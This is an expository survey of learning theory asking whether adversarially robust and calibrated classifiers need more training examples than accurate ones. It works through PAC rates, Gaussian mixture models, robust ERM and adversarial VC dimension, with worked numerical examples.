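# Do Adversarial Robustness and Calibration Require More Training Examples than Classification Accuracy?

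## What is being compared: accuracy, robustness, calibration and the number of examples

A classifier is a rule that assigns a label to an input, such as "normal" or "abnormal" to a medical scan. In supervised learning, an algorithm called the learner builds this rule from training examples, which are inputs paired with their correct labels. Classifiers are usually judged by their accuracy, the share of new inputs they label correctly. Users often also want adversarial robustness and calibration. Adversarial robustness means that the label stays correct when someone slightly alters the input. Calibration means that the probabilities a classifier outputs match how often the outcomes occur, so that among a thousand scans given an 80% chance of being abnormal, about 800 are.

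An accurate classifier can lack both robustness and calibration. *Theoretical Foundations of Adversarially Robust Learning* (Montasser, 2023) describes two well-known failures of robustness, in which noise too faint for people to see can fool an image recognizer and small stickers on a traffic sign can fool a self-driving car. Labelled examples take effort to collect, so learning theorists have asked how many more each property requires than accuracy does. Their answers range from no extra examples to many times as many. Much of this variation comes from differences in what counts as success and which data the guarantee has to cover.

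### Three kinds of error

Let (X, Y) be a random example from an unknown distribution D, with the label Y equal to 0 or 1. The classification error of a classifier h is the probability that h mislabels such an example:

err(h) = P[ h(X) ≠ Y ].

Robust error requires a perturbation set U(x) for every input x, meaning the altered versions that an adversary may substitute for x. For images, Hanneke and Shaeiri (2026), in *Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Optimal VC Rates*, give the standard choice: all images in which each pixel value differs from that of x by at most a small radius ρ. The robust error is then

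rob(h) = P[ h(z) ≠ Y for at least one z in U(X) ].

An example counts as an error if the classifier gets even one altered input z wrong. A prediction for z is wrong if it differs from the label of the original input, although some authors use the true label of z instead, which matters when an alteration can change it.

Calibration concerns a model f that states a probability f(x) that the label is 1. Such a model also classifies, by answering 1 whenever f(x) is at least 1/2. The usual measure, which *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability* (2025) describes as arguably the most popular one, is the expected calibration error:

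ECE(f) = E | E[Y | f(X)] − f(X) |.

Calibration error is the average gap between a stated probability and the actual frequency of label 1 among the inputs given that probability, with each gap weighted by the probability that an input falls in that group. *Calibrated Multiaccuracy* (2026) gives an equivalent form, the maximum of E[ s(f(X)) · (Y − f(X)) ] over all functions s with values +1 and −1. Because s depends only on the stated probability, calibration is a condition on a single number per input, however many coordinates the input has. In practice, analysts sort the stated probabilities into bins and compare the average stated probability with the frequency of label 1 in each bin. According to *V-ECE* (2026), this estimate is biased, usually upward, and requires someone to choose the number of bins.

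### A worked example on a line

Suppose five equally likely inputs lie at positions 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5. Inputs 1 and 2 always have label 0, and the others always have label 1. A classifier predicts label 1 above a threshold of 3.5 and label 0 below it. It assigns label 1 a probability of 0.9 above the threshold and 0.1 below it. An adversary may shift any input by up to ρ = 0.6.

Only input 3 gets the wrong label, so the classification error is 1/5, or 0.2. The robust error also includes input 4, because the adversary can move it to 3.4, where the predicted label changes to 0. The adversary cannot move inputs 1, 2 and 5 across the threshold, so the robust error is 2/5, or 0.4. The calibration error is the weighted sum of the gaps between the frequency of label 1 and its predicted probability in each group. In the left-hand group, inputs 1, 2 and 3, the frequency is 1/3 and the predicted probability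 is 0.1, so the gap multiplied by the group's weight of 3/5 is 0.14. In the right-hand group, the frequency is 1 and the predicted probability is 0.9, so the gap multiplied by the weight of 2/5 is 0.04. The calibration error is therefore 0.18.

| Threshold | Stated probability (left, right) | Classification error | Robust error | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 | 0.1, 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.18 |
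| 3.5 | 1/3, 1 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0 |
| 3.2 | 0.1, 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.18 |
| 2.5 | 0.1, 0.9 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.10 |

Changing the stated probabilities to 1/3 and 1 makes the calibration perfect but does not change the classification error or the robust error. Moving the threshold from 3.5 to 3.2 halves the robust error without improving accuracy. A threshold at 2.5 labels every unaltered input correctly, but inputs 2 and 3 are then close enough to the threshold for the adversary to push either one across.

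Accuracy and calibration do not imply each other, as a two-point example in *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability* shows. Inputs a and b are equally likely, and a always has label 0 while b always has label 1. A model that predicts a probability of 1/2 for label 1 on both inputs is perfectly calibrated but does not distinguish between them. If it instead predicts 0.49 for a and 0.51 for b, it labels every input correctly, but its calibration error rises from 0 to 0.49. *Sample-efficient Multiclass Calibration under $\ell_p$ Error* (2025) points out that a calibrated predictor may be uninformative, so anyone who requires calibration has to require accuracy separately. In the five-point example, a model that predicts 0.6 for every input has no calibration error but mislabels inputs 1 and 2.

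### How many examples accuracy needs

*The Optimal Sample Complexity of PAC Learning* (Hanneke, 2015) defines sample complexity as the smallest number of training examples with which some learner can produce, with probability at least 1 − δ, a classifier whose error is at most ε. The failure probability δ allows for unlucky draws, such as a training set that consists entirely of copies of input 5. PAC stands for "probably approximately correct", where "probably" refers to δ and "approximately" refers to ε.

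The number of examples needed is finite only under some restriction, so learning theory fixes a class H of classifiers as a benchmark. In the realizable setting, some classifier in H is assumed to have zero error. The agnostic setting drops this assumption and requires the learner's error to be within ε of that of the best classifier in H.

The number of examples needed depends on the size of H, as measured by its Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension d. H shatters a set of points if, for every way of labeling them 0 or 1, some member of H produces that labeling, and d is the size of the largest set that H shatters. Thresholds on a line (0 to the left, 1 to the right) have d = 1, because they can give a single point either label, but no threshold can label the left point of a pair 1 and the right point 0. Linear classifiers on p coordinates have d = p + 1.

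Some results on robustness also involve the dual VC dimension d\*, which swaps the roles of classifiers and inputs. It is the largest number of classifiers in H whose answers form every possible pattern as the input varies. For thresholds, d\* is also 1. Montasser notes that d\* is always below 2^(d+1), that some classes come close to this limit, and that d and d\* are of the same order for linear classifiers.

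The standard rates for accuracy, which Zou (2026), in *The Optimal Sample Complexity of Agnostic PAC Learning for Partial Concept Classes*, sets out together, are

- realizable: n of order (d + log(1/δ)) / ε,
- agnostic: n of order (d + log(1/δ)) / ε².

Both rates are tight up to constant factors. The 1/ε in the realizable rate comes from rare inputs. *Optimal Quantum Sample Complexity of Learning Algorithms* (2016) uses a distribution with one common input of probability 1 − 4ε and d rare inputs of probability 4ε/d each, all of which H shatters together. A training set of d/(8ε) examples contains on average only d/2 draws of rare inputs, so at least half of the rare inputs typically remain unseen, with a combined probability of at least 2ε. Because H shatters the inputs, the training examples don't constrain the labels of the unseen ones. The learner guesses these labels wrong half the time,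 which gives an error of at least ε.

The 1/ε² comes instead from the difficulty of detecting a slight bias in a coin. Suppose the label of some input is 1 with probability either 1/2 + ε or 1/2 − ε. Over n examples, the expected number of 1s differs by 2εn between the two cases, while chance moves the count by about √n/2, so the difference stands out only once n is of order 1/ε². The same rate can also arise without noisy labels. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity of Deterministic Agnostic PAC Learning* (Ben-David, Mansouri and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier result by Ben-David and Urner that, for some classes, the number of examples needed stays at order d/ε² even when every input has one fixed label, provided that the labelling rule may lie outside H.

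Most real problems lie between the two settings, since the best classifier in H makes a few mistakes. Mathiasen, Qian and Zhivotovskiy (2026), in *An Optimal Agnostic PAC Algorithm*, settled this intermediate range. If the best member of H has error L\*, their learner exceeds it by an amount of order

√( L\*(d + log(1/δ)) / n ) + (d + log(1/δ)) / n,

and no learner can do better in general by more than a constant factor. To get a feel for the sizes, take d = 10, δ = 0.05 and ε = 0.01, and set the constants to one. The realizable rate comes to about 1,300 examples and the agnostic rate to about 130,000. With L\* = 0.05 the intermediate formula gives roughly 8,900. These figures show proportions only. The constant in the theorem of Mathiasen and colleagues is 200 million, so nobody should read such a bound as advice on how much data to collect.

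### Which learners, and which distributions

A proper learner must return a member of H. The most familiar proper learner is empirical risk minimization (ERM), which picks the member with the fewest errors on the training set. Robust empirical risk minimization (RERM) instead picks the member with the fewest robust errors on the training set. Hanneke and Shaeiri treat RERM as the formal version of adversarial training, which trains a model on inputs altered to fool it.

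An improper learner may return any classifier, such as a majority vote over several members of H, which can fall outside H. For example, if H consists of intervals on the line, with label 1 inside and 0 outside, a vote among the intervals from 0 to 10, from 0 to 2 and from 8 to 10 gives label 1 on two separate stretches, which no single interval can do. This freedom helps little with plain accuracy. According to *Revisiting Agnostic PAC Learning* (2024), ERM's rate in the realizable setting is the best that proper learners can guarantee, and it exceeds the optimal rate only by a factor of log(1/ε) on the term with d.

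All the rates so far are distribution-free. The learner must succeed on every distribution, so the hardest one determines how many examples are needed. A distribution-specific result concerns one named family of distributions, where learning may need far fewer examples. In the five-point example, suppose the learner places its threshold midway between the largest input it has seen with label 0 and the smallest it has seen with label 1. Its classification error is exactly zero once inputs 2 and 3 have both appeared, and after 17 examples the chance that either is still missing is at most 2 × 0.8^17, or about 4.5%. By contrast, no finite number of examples gives a distribution-free guarantee of zero error, even for thresholds, because for any sample size there is a distribution where the inputs on either side of the threshold are so rare that the sample will probably miss them.

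Montasser cautions that distribution-specific learning is hard to characterize in general, and that ERM is not always the best method there, even for ordinary accuracy. Robustness may require many extra examples on a family of distributions where accuracy needs unusually few, yet add nothing to the number needed in the distribution-free setting, because accuracy alone already requires many there.

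### A fixed level, or the best achievable level

The number of examples required can mean the number needed to bring an error below a fixed level, say 5%, or to bring it within ε of the lowest error that any member of H achieves. For robustness, these two numbers are quite different.

Reaching a given robust error never takes fewer examples than reaching the same classification error on the same distribution, provided that U(x) contains x. Every example that h mislabels is then also a robust error, so err(h) ≤ rob(h). A learner that gets its robust error below 5% with n examples has therefore also got its classification error below 5%. Montasser's framework requires only that U(x) be nonempty, so the condition is an extra assumption, but the pixel-radius sets used in image classification satisfy it.

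The argument fails when each goal has its own benchmark. If an adversary can turn any input into any other, only a constant classifier can be robust, and the best achievable robust error is the frequency of the rarer label. To match that error within ε, a learner only has to find out which label is more common, which takes at most order log(1/δ)/ε² examples whatever the value of d. Accuracy needs order (d + log(1/δ))/ε². Robustness can therefore take fewer examples than accuracy, but in this case it is useless because the classifier ignores its input. Hanneke and Shaeiri point out that for a fixed class and a fixed choice of perturbation sets, the number of examples needed may be much smaller than the general rate. At the other extreme, if U(x) contains only x, robust error equals classification error, so a guarantee that must hold for every choice of perturbation sets needs at least as many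 examples as ordinary learning.

The distinction disappears for calibration alone, because predicting the overall frequency of label 1 for every input always achieves zero calibration error. It applies again when accuracy is also required. For example, *Sample-efficient Multiclass Calibration under $\ell_p$ Error* requires a calibration error of at most ε and an accuracy within ε of the original classifier's.

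A fixed level can also be impossible to reach. In the five-point example, every classifier has a robust error of at least 0.2, because the adversary can move both input 2 and input 3 to position 2.5, where a classifier can give only one answer but the two inputs have different labels. More data therefore would not help a learner reach a target of 0.1.

*Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) presents a model with this kind of conflict between robustness and accuracy. The label is +1 or −1 with equal probability. The first coordinate of the input equals the label 95% of the time. Each of the many other coordinates is only weakly related to the label, with Gaussian noise of variance 1 around a mean of η times the label, where η is tiny. Averaging these weak coordinates cancels most of the noise and gives an accuracy above 99%, but an adversary who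 shifts each weak coordinate by 2η reverses their means and reduces the averaging rule's accuracy to below 1%. After the attack, a typical example of one class looks like an unaltered example of the other class whose first coordinate is wrong, and such unaltered examples are 19 times rarer. A classifier that gets the rare examples right must therefore fail on the attacked ones. Tsipras and colleagues prove that robust accuracy is at most 19 times the ordinary classification error, so a classifier with 99% accuracy has at most 19% robust accuracy. Using only the first coordinate gives 95% ordinary accuracy and 95% robust accuracy. The limit applies even to a classifier built with full knowledge of the distribution, so extra training examples cannot remove it.

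## Two Gaussian classes: one example for accuracy, many for robustness

In the model of Tsipras and colleagues, no amount of data produces a classifier that is both highly accurate and robust. *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) studies a model where such a classifier exists. One training example is enough to find an accurate classifier, but the number needed to find a robust one grows with the number of input coordinates.

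### The model and the theorems

The label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability. The input x has p coordinates and follows a normal (Gaussian) distribution centred on yθ, with independent noise of standard deviation σ in every coordinate:

x ~ N(yθ, σ²I).

The two classes are round clouds of points centred on θ and −θ, and the learner does not know θ. The length of θ is √p, so a typical coordinate is about 1 in size. The noise level σ can be as large as a constant times p^(1/4). For a photograph from the CIFAR-10 dataset, with 32 × 32 pixels and three colour values per pixel, p is 3,072 and p^(1/4) is about 7.4. Noise this large hides the signal in any single coordinate. A classifier that adds up all the coordinates can still separate the classes, because the signal in the sum grows in proportion to p and the noise only in proportion to σ√p.

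The adversary may change every coordinate by up to ρ. Schmidt and colleagues prove three results, in which c and c′ stand for fixed constants:

- If σ ≤ c·p^(1/4), the linear classifier with weights w = yx, built from a single example, has a classification error of at most 1% with high probability.
- If σ ≤ p^(1/4)/32, the linear classifier whose weights are the average of yx over n examples has a robust error of at most 1% with high probability, provided that n ≥ 64ρ²√p. This holds for ρ between p^(−1/4)/4 and 1/4. For smaller ρ, one example is enough.
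- If σ = c·p^(1/4) and θ itself comes from the distribution N(0, I), every learner has an expected robust error of at least (1 − 1/p)/2 whenever n ≤ c′ρ²√p / log p.

A classifier that always predicts +1 has a robust error of 1/2. With fewer than order ρ²√p/log p examples, no learner does meaningfully better than that, while simple averaging succeeds with order ρ²√p. For a fixed ρ, robustness therefore requires between √p/log p and √p times as many examples as accuracy, ignoring constants. With p = 3,072, √p/ln p is about 7 and √p is about 55. *Robust Alignment* (Wang, Ye et al., 2026) restates this gap and adds that order √p unlabelled points can close it.

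The comparison is specific to this distribution, where accuracy takes unusually few examples. One is enough here, whereas a distribution-free guarantee for linear classifiers requires order p/ε examples for accuracy alone. Schmidt and colleagues note that standard bounds based on margins, the distances between the data and the decision boundary, would have missed the gap because they already require a number of examples that grows with p for ordinary accuracy.

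### How the averaging classifier fails

The average of yx over n examples equals θ plus some leftover noise:

w = θ + (σ/√n)·g,

where g has independent standard normal coordinates. The classifier answers with the sign of ⟨w, x⟩, the sum of the products wᵢxᵢ. On a fresh example its answer is right when the score y⟨w, x⟩ is positive. This score is normal with mean ⟨w, θ⟩ and standard deviation σ‖w‖, where ‖w‖ is the length of w. If Q(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable exceeds t, then

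err = Q( ⟨w, θ⟩ / (σ‖w‖) ).

To lower the score as far as possible, the adversary shifts each coordinate by ρ in the direction opposite to its weight. The shift in coordinate i costs the classifier ρ|wᵢ|, so the total loss is ρ times the sum of the absolute weights, written ‖w‖₁. The robust error is therefore

rob = Q( (⟨w, θ⟩ − ρ‖w‖₁) / (σ‖w‖) ).

The leftover noise changes ⟨w, θ⟩ little but can make ‖w‖₁ much larger. In ⟨w, θ⟩, the errors in the weights have random signs and mostly cancel, so the sum stays at p, give or take σ√(p/n). They don't cancel in ‖w‖₁, because a weight adds to the sum whether its sign is right or wrong. When σ/√n is well above 1, the weights are mostly noise and ‖w‖₁ is about 0.8·pσ/√n, compared with roughly p for the true weights. The classifier gains almost nothing from these noisy weights, but the adversary can exploit every one of them.

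The adversary cancels the whole average score when ρ · 0.8·pσ/√n exceeds p, or equivalently when n is below about 0.64ρ²σ². Since σ² can be of order √p, this threshold explains the ρ²√p in the theorems.

The leftover noise also lengthens w, which spreads out the score and does hurt accuracy. With one example and a large σ, the ratio of the score's mean to its spread is about √p/σ². This ratio stays constant when σ grows like p^(1/4), which is why one example is still enough at that noise level.

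When p = 3,072, every coordinate of θ is 1, σ = 4 and ρ = 0.5, the formulas give the following values for a typical training set.

| Training examples | Average score | Adversary removes | Spread of score | Classification error | Robust error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3,072 | 5,055 | 914 | 0.04% | 98.5% |
| 4 | 3,072 | 2,751 | 496 | under 0.001% | 26% |
| 8 | 3,072 | 2,149 | 384 | under 0.001% | 0.8% |
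| 16 | 3,072 | 1,792 | 314 | under 0.001% | 0.002% |
| unlimited | 3,072 | 1,536 | 222 | under 0.001% | under 0.001% |

The classifier built from one example misclassifies about four in ten thousand unaltered inputs, but the adversary can fool it on nearly all of them. Eight examples bring the robust error below 1%.

The gap of eight examples to one is modest, and it widens slowly as the number of coordinates p grows. With p a hundred times larger and σ raised in proportion to p^(1/4), one example still gives an accurate classifier, but a robust one takes 42. Increasing p another hundredfold raises that number to about 340. The growth approaches the √p rate, tenfold for each hundredfold increase in p, only at very large p.

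### Why a cleverer learner does not help

The calculation above covers one learner, but the lower bound of Schmidt and colleagues covers every learner, including those that return non-linear classifiers and those with unlimited computing time.

Their proof treats θ as random, with distribution N(0, I), and asks what the training set reveals about it. Let x̄ be the average of yx over the n training examples. Given the training set, θ is normal with its centre at

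m = n/(n + σ²) · x̄.

From the learner's point of view, a fresh input with label +1 then comes from a normal distribution centred on m, and one with label −1 from a distribution of the same shape centred on −m. If no coordinate of m is larger than ρ in absolute value, the adversary can subtract m from every input with label +1 and add m to every input with label −1. Both classes then have the same distribution, centred on zero, so no rule can tell them apart and the error is at least 1/2.

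Each coordinate of m has standard deviation √(n/(n + σ²)), and the largest of the p coordinates is about √(2 ln p) times as big. This largest coordinate stays below ρ as long as n is below order ρ²σ²/ln p, which gives the bound. The bound includes ln p because the adversary has to cover the largest coordinate of m.

This adversary doesn't need to know the classifier, because the training set alone determines m and the same shift defeats every classifier trained on that set. Researchers had often observed that an attack designed for one neural network also fools others, and Schmidt and colleagues point out that the Gaussian model already shows this effect. The adversary also applies the same shift to every input of a class, so the bound still holds without an adversary if the class centres move by up to ρ per coordinate between training and use.

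The bound averages over all directions of θ, so it does not apply to a learner with prior knowledge of θ. For the case in the table, a learner who knew that all the coordinates of θ were equal could recover θ from a single example by averaging over the coordinates. Schmidt and colleagues accept that prior knowledge may similarly reduce the number of examples needed for real images, and suggest building more of it into classifier design.

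The other limitation is the constants. In its explicit form, the lower bound applies when n ≤ ρ²σ²/(8 ln p). For p = 3,072, the size of a CIFAR-10 image, and σ = p^(1/4), this limit is 0.86ρ², which is less than one example for any ρ up to 1. The upper bound assumes σ ≤ p^(1/4)/32, or 0.23 at this p. At that noise level, one example already gives a robust classifier for ρ = 1/4. With σ = p^(1/4)/32 and ρ = 1/4, the lower bound does not exceed one example until p reaches about 16 trillion. The theorems therefore establish how the gap grows with p, but not that a gap exists at the size of a CIFAR-10 image. The calculation in the table does show a gap at that size, though only for the averaging classifier and at a higher noise level.

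### Inputs with only two values

Schmidt and colleagues also studied a model in which robustness requires no extra training examples if the learner uses the right kind of classifier. In their Bernoulli model, every coordinate of the input and of θ is either +1 or −1. Coordinate i of the input equals yθᵢ with probability 1/2 + τ and −yθᵢ otherwise. One example is enough to give a linear classifier with at most 1% classification error, even when the bias τ is as small as a constant times p^(−1/4). For p = 3,072, their formula requires τ to be at least 0.166, and at that minimum each coordinate agrees with its class about two times in three.

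Linear classifiers have the same weakness here as in the Gaussian model. With only a few examples, the signs of many weights are uncertain, and the wrong signs add to ‖w‖₁ without adding to the average score. Schmidt and colleagues prove that a learner restricted to linear classifiers has a robust error close to 1/2 unless n is at least of order ρ²p/log p. Linear classifiers can only withstand ρ up to order τ, and when both are of order p^(−1/4), this bound is of order √p/log p, as in the Gaussian model.

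Linear classifiers have limited robustness even with unlimited data. With perfect weights w = θ, the average score is 2τp and the adversary reduces it by ρp, so the average score becomes negative when ρ exceeds 2τ, which is 0.33 in the example. When ρ exceeds 3τ, every linear classifier has a robust error of at least 1/6.

A small non-linear step before classification removes the problem. This step rounds each coordinate to +1 if it is at least 0 and to −1 otherwise. If the adversary lowers a coordinate from +1 to 0.1, for example, rounding returns it to +1. For any ρ below 1, rounding restores the original input exactly, so the robust error equals the classification error, and one example is enough for both accuracy and robustness.

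Rounding cannot do the same for Gaussian inputs, because many of their coordinates lie close to zero, where a small shift changes the rounded value. The lower bound for the Gaussian model covers every classifier, including those that round, so the need for more data is unavoidable. The other model needs equally few examples for accuracy, but its need for more data to achieve robustness comes from the choice of linear classifiers. Schmidt and colleagues suggest this difference as one reason why nearly black-and-white images of digits are easier to defend than colour photographs.

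### The excess over the best achievable robust error

Dan, Wei and Ravikumar (2020), in *Sharp Statistical Guarantees for Adversarially Robust Gaussian Classification*, count the examples a learner needs to approach the lowest robust error any classifier can achieve, rather than to reach a fixed level such as 1%. They allow noise with any covariance matrix and an adversary who can add any vector from a convex, symmetric set. The case of independent noise with σ = 1 shows the main idea.

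The adversary's best strategy is to pull the two class centres together. Let z be the allowed shift that brings θ closest to zero. If the adversary can change each coordinate by up to ρ, then θ − z is θ with each coordinate moved towards zero by ρ, or set to zero if it was already within ρ of zero. The best robust classifier is the ordinary best classifier for two classes centred on θ − z and −(θ − z). Dan and colleagues call r = 2‖θ − z‖ the adversarial signal-to-noise ratio, and the lowest achievable robust error is Q(r/2). Without an adversary, z is zero and r is the usual signal-to-noise ratio.

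Two problems with the same ordinary ratio can have very different adversarial ratios. To adapt one of their examples, let p = 3,072 and let θ have length 6. If θ spreads this length evenly across its coordinates, each is about 0.108, and an adversary with ρ = 0.108 removes the signal completely. If the first coordinate is 6 and the rest are 0, the same adversary only reduces that coordinate to 5.89, and the best robust error is about two in a billion.

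Dan and colleagues construct a learner that estimates the class centre and the covariance from the data and puts them into the formula for the best robust classifier. Its excess robust error is at most of order

r · e^(−r²/8) · p/n.

They also prove that no learner can guarantee an excess error below order e^(−(1/8 + o(1))r²) · p/n for all problems with the same r, where o(1) is a term that shrinks as r grows. The excess error for ordinary classification has the same form, with the ordinary ratio in place of r. The adversary therefore only makes r smaller and does not change the dependence on p/n.

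The lower bound for robust learning follows from a known lower bound for ordinary classification. An adversary who adds the fixed shift z to one class and subtracts it from the other turns the task into ordinary classification with closer centres, so robust learning is at least as hard as that problem.

Ignoring factors of r, these rates imply that reaching a given excess error takes e^((‖θ‖² − ‖θ − z‖²)/2) times as many examples for robustness as for accuracy. If the adversary can move the input by a distance of up to ρ in any direction, the exponent is ρ‖θ‖ − ρ²/2. With ‖θ‖ = 4, robustness to ρ = 0.25 takes about 2.6 times as many examples, and robustness to ρ = 2 takes about 400 times as many. Dan and colleagues find that the factor stays constant when ρ is at most of order 1/‖θ‖, but can grow like a power of p, or exponentially in p, for stronger adversaries and longer θ.

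The factor of 400 depends on requiring the same absolute excess error with and without an adversary, although the best achievable error is higher with one. In the same example, the best achievable error rises from 0.003% to 2.3%, and an excess of 0.001 percentage points is a much stricter target over 2.3% than over 0.003%. If the target is instead an excess of a fixed fraction of the best achievable error, such as a tenth, the exponentials cancel. Both tasks then take order p examples, up to factors of r, and robustness requires few extra examples.

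The rates of Dan and colleagues describe how quickly a learner with plenty of data approaches the best robust classifier, which is a later stage of learning than the one Schmidt and colleagues study, when a useful robust classifier first appears. The learner of Dan and colleagues must invert an estimated covariance matrix, which requires more than p examples. For p = 3,072 that means thousands of examples, while the averaging classifier in the table became robust with eight.

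With plenty of data, averaging is no longer the right method, because its weights tend to θ, which is best for ordinary accuracy, rather than θ − z. Dan and colleagues ran simulations with 50 coordinates and ρ = 0.1, setting every coordinate of θ except the first to 0.1. When the first is 1.1, the best robust classifier uses only that coordinate and has a robust error of 15.9%. The averaging classifier also uses the other 49, which the adversary can neutralise, and its robust error tends to 19.9%. In the simulations, which went up to 12,800 examples, its excess error levelled off above zero, while the excess error of their own learner tends to zero. The earlier example with equal coordinates avoids this problem because θ and θ − z point in the same direction.

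*Provable tradeoffs in adversarially robust classification* (2020) proves that when the two classes differ in size, no classifier minimizes both the classification error and the robust error, even if the learner knows the distribution.

Kumano (2026), in *Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures*, found a similar rate for a simplified version of the transformer, the type of neural network behind current language models. This model receives N labelled examples of a new two-Gaussian task as part of its input, then classifies an altered input without any change to its weights. With enough layers and suitable weights, its excess robust error is at most of order 1/N, even though the N examples are unaltered. Kumano also proves, under mild conditions, that robust prediction needs more examples than ordinary prediction to reach the same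 excess error. This agrees with Dan and colleagues' result that the adversary changes the constant in front of 1/n but not the rate.

### When more data makes a robustly trained model worse

All the learners so far improve with more data, or at least level off. *The Curious Case of Adversarially Robust Models* (Min, Chen and Karbasi, 2020) proves that the test loss of an adversarially trained model can rise as the training set grows. The effect depends on the adversary's strength. With a weak adversary, more data always lowers the test loss. With a medium one, the test loss can fall, then rise, then fall again. With a strong one, more data raises the test loss, except perhaps for a short drop at the start.

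A small example shows why the loss on unaltered test data can rise. Suppose θ has 3,072 coordinates, all equal to 0.2, with σ = 1 and ρ = 0.5. A learner chooses weights between −1 and 1 to maximize the average score on the training set after the adversary's attack. It gives a weight of +1 or −1 to each coordinate whose training average exceeds 0.5 in absolute value, and 0 to every other coordinate, because the adversary could reverse that coordinate's contribution.

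With one example, the training averages are so noisy that most coordinates pass the test. They have the right sign more often than the wrong one, and accuracy on unaltered inputs is about 97%. With ten examples it is above 99.9%. With a hundred, the averages are close to 0.2, only about four coordinates still pass by chance, and accuracy drops to about 65%. With 200, usually no coordinate passes, and the classifier can only guess.

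In this example no classifier can be robust, because the adversary can erase every coordinate of θ. With more data, the learned classifier comes to reflect this and loses the accuracy it had reached by accident. Such results show that a model can get worse at one goal as it approaches the optimum for the goal it was trained on, not that robustness takes fewer examples than accuracy.

### When examples and coordinates grow together

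Schmidt and colleagues prove their theorems for training sets much smaller than p, while Dan and colleagues derive rates for much larger ones. When n and p are of similar size, order-of-magnitude bounds give little information about the errors. Researchers in high-dimensional statistics have computed these errors exactly in the limit where n and p both grow and n/p stays fixed.

Tanner, Vilucchio and colleagues (2024), in *A High Dimensional Statistical Model for Adversarial Training*, did so for linear classifiers that minimize a convex loss on worst-case altered inputs. Their inputs come from a single Gaussian cloud centred on zero, rather than the two clouds of Schmidt and colleagues, and a plane through the centre divides the two labels, possibly with some label noise. The classification error depends on the angle between the learned weights and the true ones. Without label noise, it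 is the angle divided by 180°, so an angle of 18° means an error of 10%. The robust error is the classification error plus the boundary error, which is the probability that an input gets the right label but lies close enough to the learned boundary for the adversary to push it across. Solving a system of eight equations gives both terms for any given n/p.

They find that the benefit of adversarial training depends on the kind of data. If all the coordinates are alike, every form of adversarial training leads to the same performance at large n/p. Differences appear when the data contain several groups of coordinates that vary in how well they predict the label and how easily the adversary can exploit them. In such data, defending some directions lowers accuracy, while defending others does not.

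Vilucchio, Zdeborová and Loureiro (2026), in *On the Existence of Consistent Adversarial Attacks in High-Dimensional Linear Classification*, used the same kind of data to separate two sources of robust error. The usual robust error includes failures on inputs that the adversary has moved across the true boundary, where the original label is no longer correct. They define a consistent robust error, which allows only changes parallel to the true boundary, so the correct label stays the same.

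The consistent error depends only on the part of the learned weights that is perpendicular to the true weights, and this part shrinks as more data improves the learner's estimate. When the labels contain no noise and the adversary can move inputs by up to ρ, the consistent error equals the usual robust error for a smaller distance, ρ times the sine of the angle between the learned and true weights. At an angle of 18°, this distance is 0.31ρ. In their calculations, and in simulations with 500 coordinates, both errors fell as n/p increased, and the consistent error fell faster.

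Much of the usual robust error remains no matter how large the training set is. If every coordinate has standard deviation 1 and ρ is 0.5, about 38% of inputs lie within 0.5 of the true boundary. Even a classifier with exactly the right weights therefore has a robust error of about 38%, although its consistent error is zero. At any finite n/p, the consistent error also stays above zero. Vilucchio and colleagues point out that when the true weights can take a continuous range of values, even the best possible estimate is slightly misaligned, and its classification error shrinks only in proportion to p/n.

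## Learners that must return a single model from the class

Each result on Gaussian classes concerns one family of distributions. Whether a distribution-free guarantee exists for robust error can depend on which models the learner may return. Most training methods, including adversarial training, are proper, meaning that they return a member of a class H, such as all networks with a given architecture. This restriction matters little for ordinary accuracy, but it can make robust learning impossible even when H has VC dimension 1.

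### Why low training error usually means low test error

For a single classifier chosen before anyone sees the data, the training error is an average of n independent outcomes, each 0 or 1. By Hoeffding's inequality, the probability that it differs from the true error by more than ε is at most 2e^(−2nε²). So 738 examples are enough to keep the difference within 0.05 with probability at least 0.95.

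ERM picks its classifier after seeing the data, so it may pick one whose training error is low by luck. The standard remedy is uniform convergence, which means the training error and true error of every member of H differ by at most ε. If H has N members, the failure probabilities add up to at most 2N·e^(−2nε²), and n = ln(2N/δ)/(2ε²) examples are enough to keep this total at or below δ. A thousand classifiers need about 2,120 examples, only about three times as many as one classifier. Under uniform convergence, the true error of ERM's choice is at most ε above its training error. That training error is no higher than the training error of the best member of H, which is at most ε above the best member's true error. The true error of ERM's choice is therefore at most 2ε above that of the best member.

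For an infinite class, we replace N with the number of ways H can label the sample. Thresholds on a line can label n points in only n + 1 ways. In general, Sauer's lemma bounds this number by (en/d)^d for a class with VC dimension d, where e ≈ 2.718 and n ≥ d. The logarithm of this bound grows like d·log n, much more slowly than n, so uniform convergence holds once n is large enough.

The same argument works for robust error if one counts patterns of robust errors instead of labels. Each classifier turns a training set into a row of n marks, with a 1 wherever the adversary can produce a wrong answer and a 0 elsewhere. Let v be the size of the largest set of labelled examples on which the members of H produce every possible row of marks. Cullina, Bhagoji and Mittal (2018), in *PAC-learning in the presence of evasion adversaries*, call v the adversarial VC dimension. They prove that RERM comes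 within ε of the best member of H with a number of examples of order

(v·log(v/ε) + log(1/δ)) / ε².

Robustness would require few extra training examples if v were always close to d, but v can differ from d because the two depend on different sets of points. The labels a classifier gives to n inputs depend only on its predictions at those n points, while the marks depend on its predictions throughout n perturbation sets, which may contain infinitely many points.

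### A class that no proper learner can handle

In *VC Classes are Adversarially Robustly Learnable, but Only Improperly*, Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro (2019) construct classes with d = 1 and arbitrarily large v. In a small case, two inputs lie on a line at positions 10 and 20. Both have label 1, and the adversary may shift them by up to 1. Four classifiers output 1 everywhere except at a few isolated points.

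| Classifier | Points it labels 0 | Robust error at 10 | Robust error at 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | none | no | no |
| B | 10.2 | yes | no |
| C | 20.2 | no | yes |
| D | 10.4 and 20.4 | yes | yes |

The four classifiers produce all four patterns of robust errors, so v is at least 2. The VC dimension d is only 1, because at most one classifier labels any given point 0. Shattering two points would require one classifier that labels both points 0 and another that labels only the first point 0, so two classifiers would label the first point 0. The same construction with m inputs and 2^m classifiers gives v ≥ m, while d remains 1.

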